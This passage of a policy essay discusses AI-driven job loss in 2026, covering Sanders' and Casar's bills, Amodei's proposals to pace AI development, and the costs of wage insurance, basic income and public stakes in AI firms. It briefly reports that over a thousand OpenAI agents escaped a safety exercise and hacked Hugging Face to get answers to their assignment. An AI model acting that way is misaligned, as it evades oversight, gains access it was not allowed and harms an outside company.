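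Political opposition to AI is already visible, although mass job loss is not. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Senator Bernie Sanders cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 65 percent opposed new data centres in their community. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose data centres.

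It is hard to tell how much of this opposition comes from worry about jobs, because data centres can also raise electricity prices. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the hostility to data centres largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". He may be right, but he runs a company that needs data centres, so this explanation is also convenient for him.

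Bernie Sanders has used arguments about jobs and about control to support different proposals. In an interview reported in Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, Sanders asked what people would do without jobs. In March 2026 he proposed a halt to building AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. The bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Elon Musk on AI replacing all jobs and on AI as "summoning the demon".

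By September the emphasis had moved to controlling AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to stop companies "building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The act, which has not become law, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules.

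*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would protect many jobs, although its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, justify it mainly by the danger of losing control of AI. It defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is much less demanding than requiring AI to outperform the best experts at virtually everything, and it could cover a system that only does ordinary office work well. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban could prevent an intelligence explosion and still allow companies to automate most offices.

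So far, people are reacting to job losses they expect. Actual mass layoffs might produce much stronger demands to stop AI. They might also make governments more reluctant to stop it, if AI companies had become an important source of tax revenue. A halt to construction would eliminate some jobs at once, because builders and electricians currently benefit from the boom.

### Whether people without paid work would lose their say

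People have some power because others need their work. A strike costs an employer money, governments rely on taxes from wages, and a ruler who wants to use force needs soldiers who will obey. If machines did all this work, people's refusal to cooperate would have little effect. A few companies and officials might then decide who controls superintelligence and who benefits from it.

The argument is strongest for the use of force. Amodei warns in his June essay that a fully automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. He therefore wants courts and legislatures to oversee such weapons.

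The usual reply is that votes and ownership do not depend on wages. Politicians compete for the support of pensioners, who earn no wages, and shareholders can vote at a company's annual meeting without ever having worked there. This holds as long as officials respect elections and courts enforce property rights, but the worry is that they might stop once they no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Ownership also protects only people who have assets, and pensioners vote in the same elections as workers, on whom the government still depends.

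Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxing wages. Several are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one, and put much of the money into a public fund. If AI is similar, it matters a great deal whether countries have strong institutions before most people lose their jobs.

People's power would depend partly on whether mass job loss or the intelligence explosion came first. If most jobs disappeared years before superintelligence, people would have less economic leverage when governments decided how to control it, but they would have had time to organise. If the intelligence explosion came first, most people would still have jobs, but a few companies might make the important decisions before the public understood what was happening.

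### Which measures help on which path

The help people need depends on which of the paths described earlier the economy takes. A clerk who can find another job needs different help from one in a country where hardly anyone can.

| Measure | Stall or steady progress | Office jobs go first | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Useful, because new jobs last | Useful for care work and trades | Little use once robots follow |
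| Wage insurance | Useful | Most useful here | Little use once jobs run out |
| Higher taxes on capital | Optional | More necessary as wages fall | Essential for public revenue |
| Basic income | Costly for the help it gives | Useful if new jobs pay badly | Necessary for most people |
| Shared ownership of AI firms | Small returns | Growing returns | Very valuable if already in place |
| Pacing AI development | Little need | Helps only if it slows office AI too | Gives time for everything else |

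Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. Suppose an accountant on $80,000 becomes a care worker on $40,000, and the insurance pays half the loss, $20,000 a year. If all 17 million displaced office workers in the earlier example needed this, it would cost $340 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of American national income. A basic income of $1,000 a month for everyone aged 16 and over would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly ten times as much, but wage insurance only helps while there are other jobs to move to. Amodei also suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He accepts that such measures would make the economy less efficient, but expects AI's productivity gains to make up for it.

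Where most income goes to owners of capital, a government cannot pay for a basic income by taxing wages. Amodei proposes higher taxes on capital gains or on the companies concerned. Another option is to give citizens a share of the companies. Landymore gives Anthropic's value at its public offering as $1.5 trillion. At that value, a 10 percent public stake would have been worth about $550 for each American aged 16 and over. If the company became twenty times as valuable, each person's portion would be worth about $11,000, which would still not replace a salary.

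Shared ownership is a kind of insurance, because the shares would probably gain the most in scenarios where people lost the most work. A government could want some of these shares even if it didn't think superintelligence was likely. But if it waits until mass job loss is obvious, the shares may already be very expensive, and if it buys them and AI disappoints, taxpayers will lose money.

### Whether a government can wait and see

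A government might try to avoid forecasting superintelligence by tying help to labour market conditions. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) takes roughly this approach. According to Fortune (2026), it recommends responses for unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Anthropic has also collected policy ideas for different speeds of change, including taxes on automation if job losses are moderate and public wealth funds if they are dramatic.

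The unemployment rate is an unreliable trigger. In November it was well below the first threshold, but it would have been just above if labour force participation had not fallen over the previous year. A better trigger would also include the share of adults in work and the pay of people who change jobs.

Time is a bigger problem because, as Amodei points out, Congress can take several years to act. If unemployment rose from 5 percent to unprecedented levels within two years, a law passed after it crossed the first threshold might come too late. To avoid that, Congress would have to approve the emergency measures and their funding before anyone knew they were necessary.

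The need for the most expensive measures may also depend on whether there is an intelligence explosion. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment in 2030 stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal growth rate. It leaves that range only when growth is faster than ever before. According to 鲍's *Anthropic又发文* (roughly, "Anthropic Publishes Again"), that extreme scenario has growth of 15 percent a year and usually requires self-improving AI and rapid adoption. These results stop at 2030, however, and slower automation could still reach the same point in the 2040s, as Erdil's forecast implies.

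Many economists agree that preparation should start before they settle these questions. On 13 July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham published a short statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The organisers warn that the transformation could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, and they urge economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare. More than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

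The signatories included Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right. Jason Furman also signed, although in November he still found the signs of productivity gains from AI small and debatable, so people can support preparation without believing that a transformation has begun. But the statement won wide agreement partly because it is so general, and Krugman and Ferguson would probably disagree about who should pay for a basic income.

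RAND takes a similar approach to superintelligence itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its advice that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows which path AI will take. Its proposals include AI safety research, ways to share the benefits, and emergency plans. A government following this advice would still have to decide how much to spend preparing for each possibility.

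### What slowing AI research would do for jobs

Amodei's proposals for slowing AI respond mainly to the danger of losing control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he lists economic disruption among AI's risks, but says AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack changed his mind. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time to make their models safer.

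His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and slower development overall. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days and has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

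Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He assumes for the sake of argument that a dangerous level of ability is six model generations away. Six 14-day waits would then total only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is within the range Amodei hopes for, provided companies cannot use the waiting time to make progress in other ways.

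In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that AI companies should stay liable for harm. But he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

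A waiting period of this kind might do little for workers at first. Anthropic's version restricts the use of a new model for AI research, but not its sale to employers. In the earlier example, an AI company kept its 100,000 copies for research because that paid better than selling them to accountants. If a law barred those copies from research for three months, the company would have a reason to sell them to accountants sooner. The law would delay the more powerful models that threaten all jobs, but could slightly speed up the loss of some office jobs.

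A limit on data centres would affect both AI progress and the economy, because companies need chips to do research and to serve customers. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* discusses Plan A, which would put access to computing power under central authority and pay for welfare by selling data-centre permits. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind considers the plan too heavy-handed and doubts that permits could bring in enough money. If permit sales did pay for welfare, a government that wanted fewer data centres would also have to cut benefits, charge more for each permit or find another tax.

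### Whether the intelligence explosion is the wrong question

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says that AI safety discussions in San Francisco are nearly always about whether AI will soon improve itself and whether to slow progress to prevent this. He is increasingly sceptical that the debate should focus so heavily on an intelligence explosion, and he summarises the arguments on both sides, including those of Naam, Patel and METR.

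He has a good point about jobs. An office worker can lose a career to AI that improves steadily under human direction, and the Hugging Face attack happened without an intelligence explosion. A government that waited for proof of an explosion before helping workers or restraining dangerous models could act too late on both.

Amodei's reason for slowing down is that faster improvement leaves people less time to find and correct mistakes. Speed also matters for jobs, because losing the same number over five years instead of twenty-five means five times as many losses each year.

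Some people would go further and argue that distribution hardly matters compared with control, because a basic income would be worth little if machines had taken control of the government that paid it. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by a critic of this view, describes it as the belief that after a runaway in machine intelligence, "social and economic problems would be the least of our worries".

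Preventing a loss of control should usually take priority over distribution when the two compete for money or time in Congress. Governments can correct a bad tax law later, but they might never regain control of a superintelligence. This is not a reason to neglect distribution, though. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of losing control should still expect distribution to matter in the other 80 percent.

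Distribution policy could also make AI harder or easier to control. If every citizen received a yearly payment from AI companies' profits, a pause in AI development would cut everyone's income, and voters might oppose it even when it was necessary. A fixed payment from general taxation would avoid this, but the government would have to find the money elsewhere if AI profits fell.
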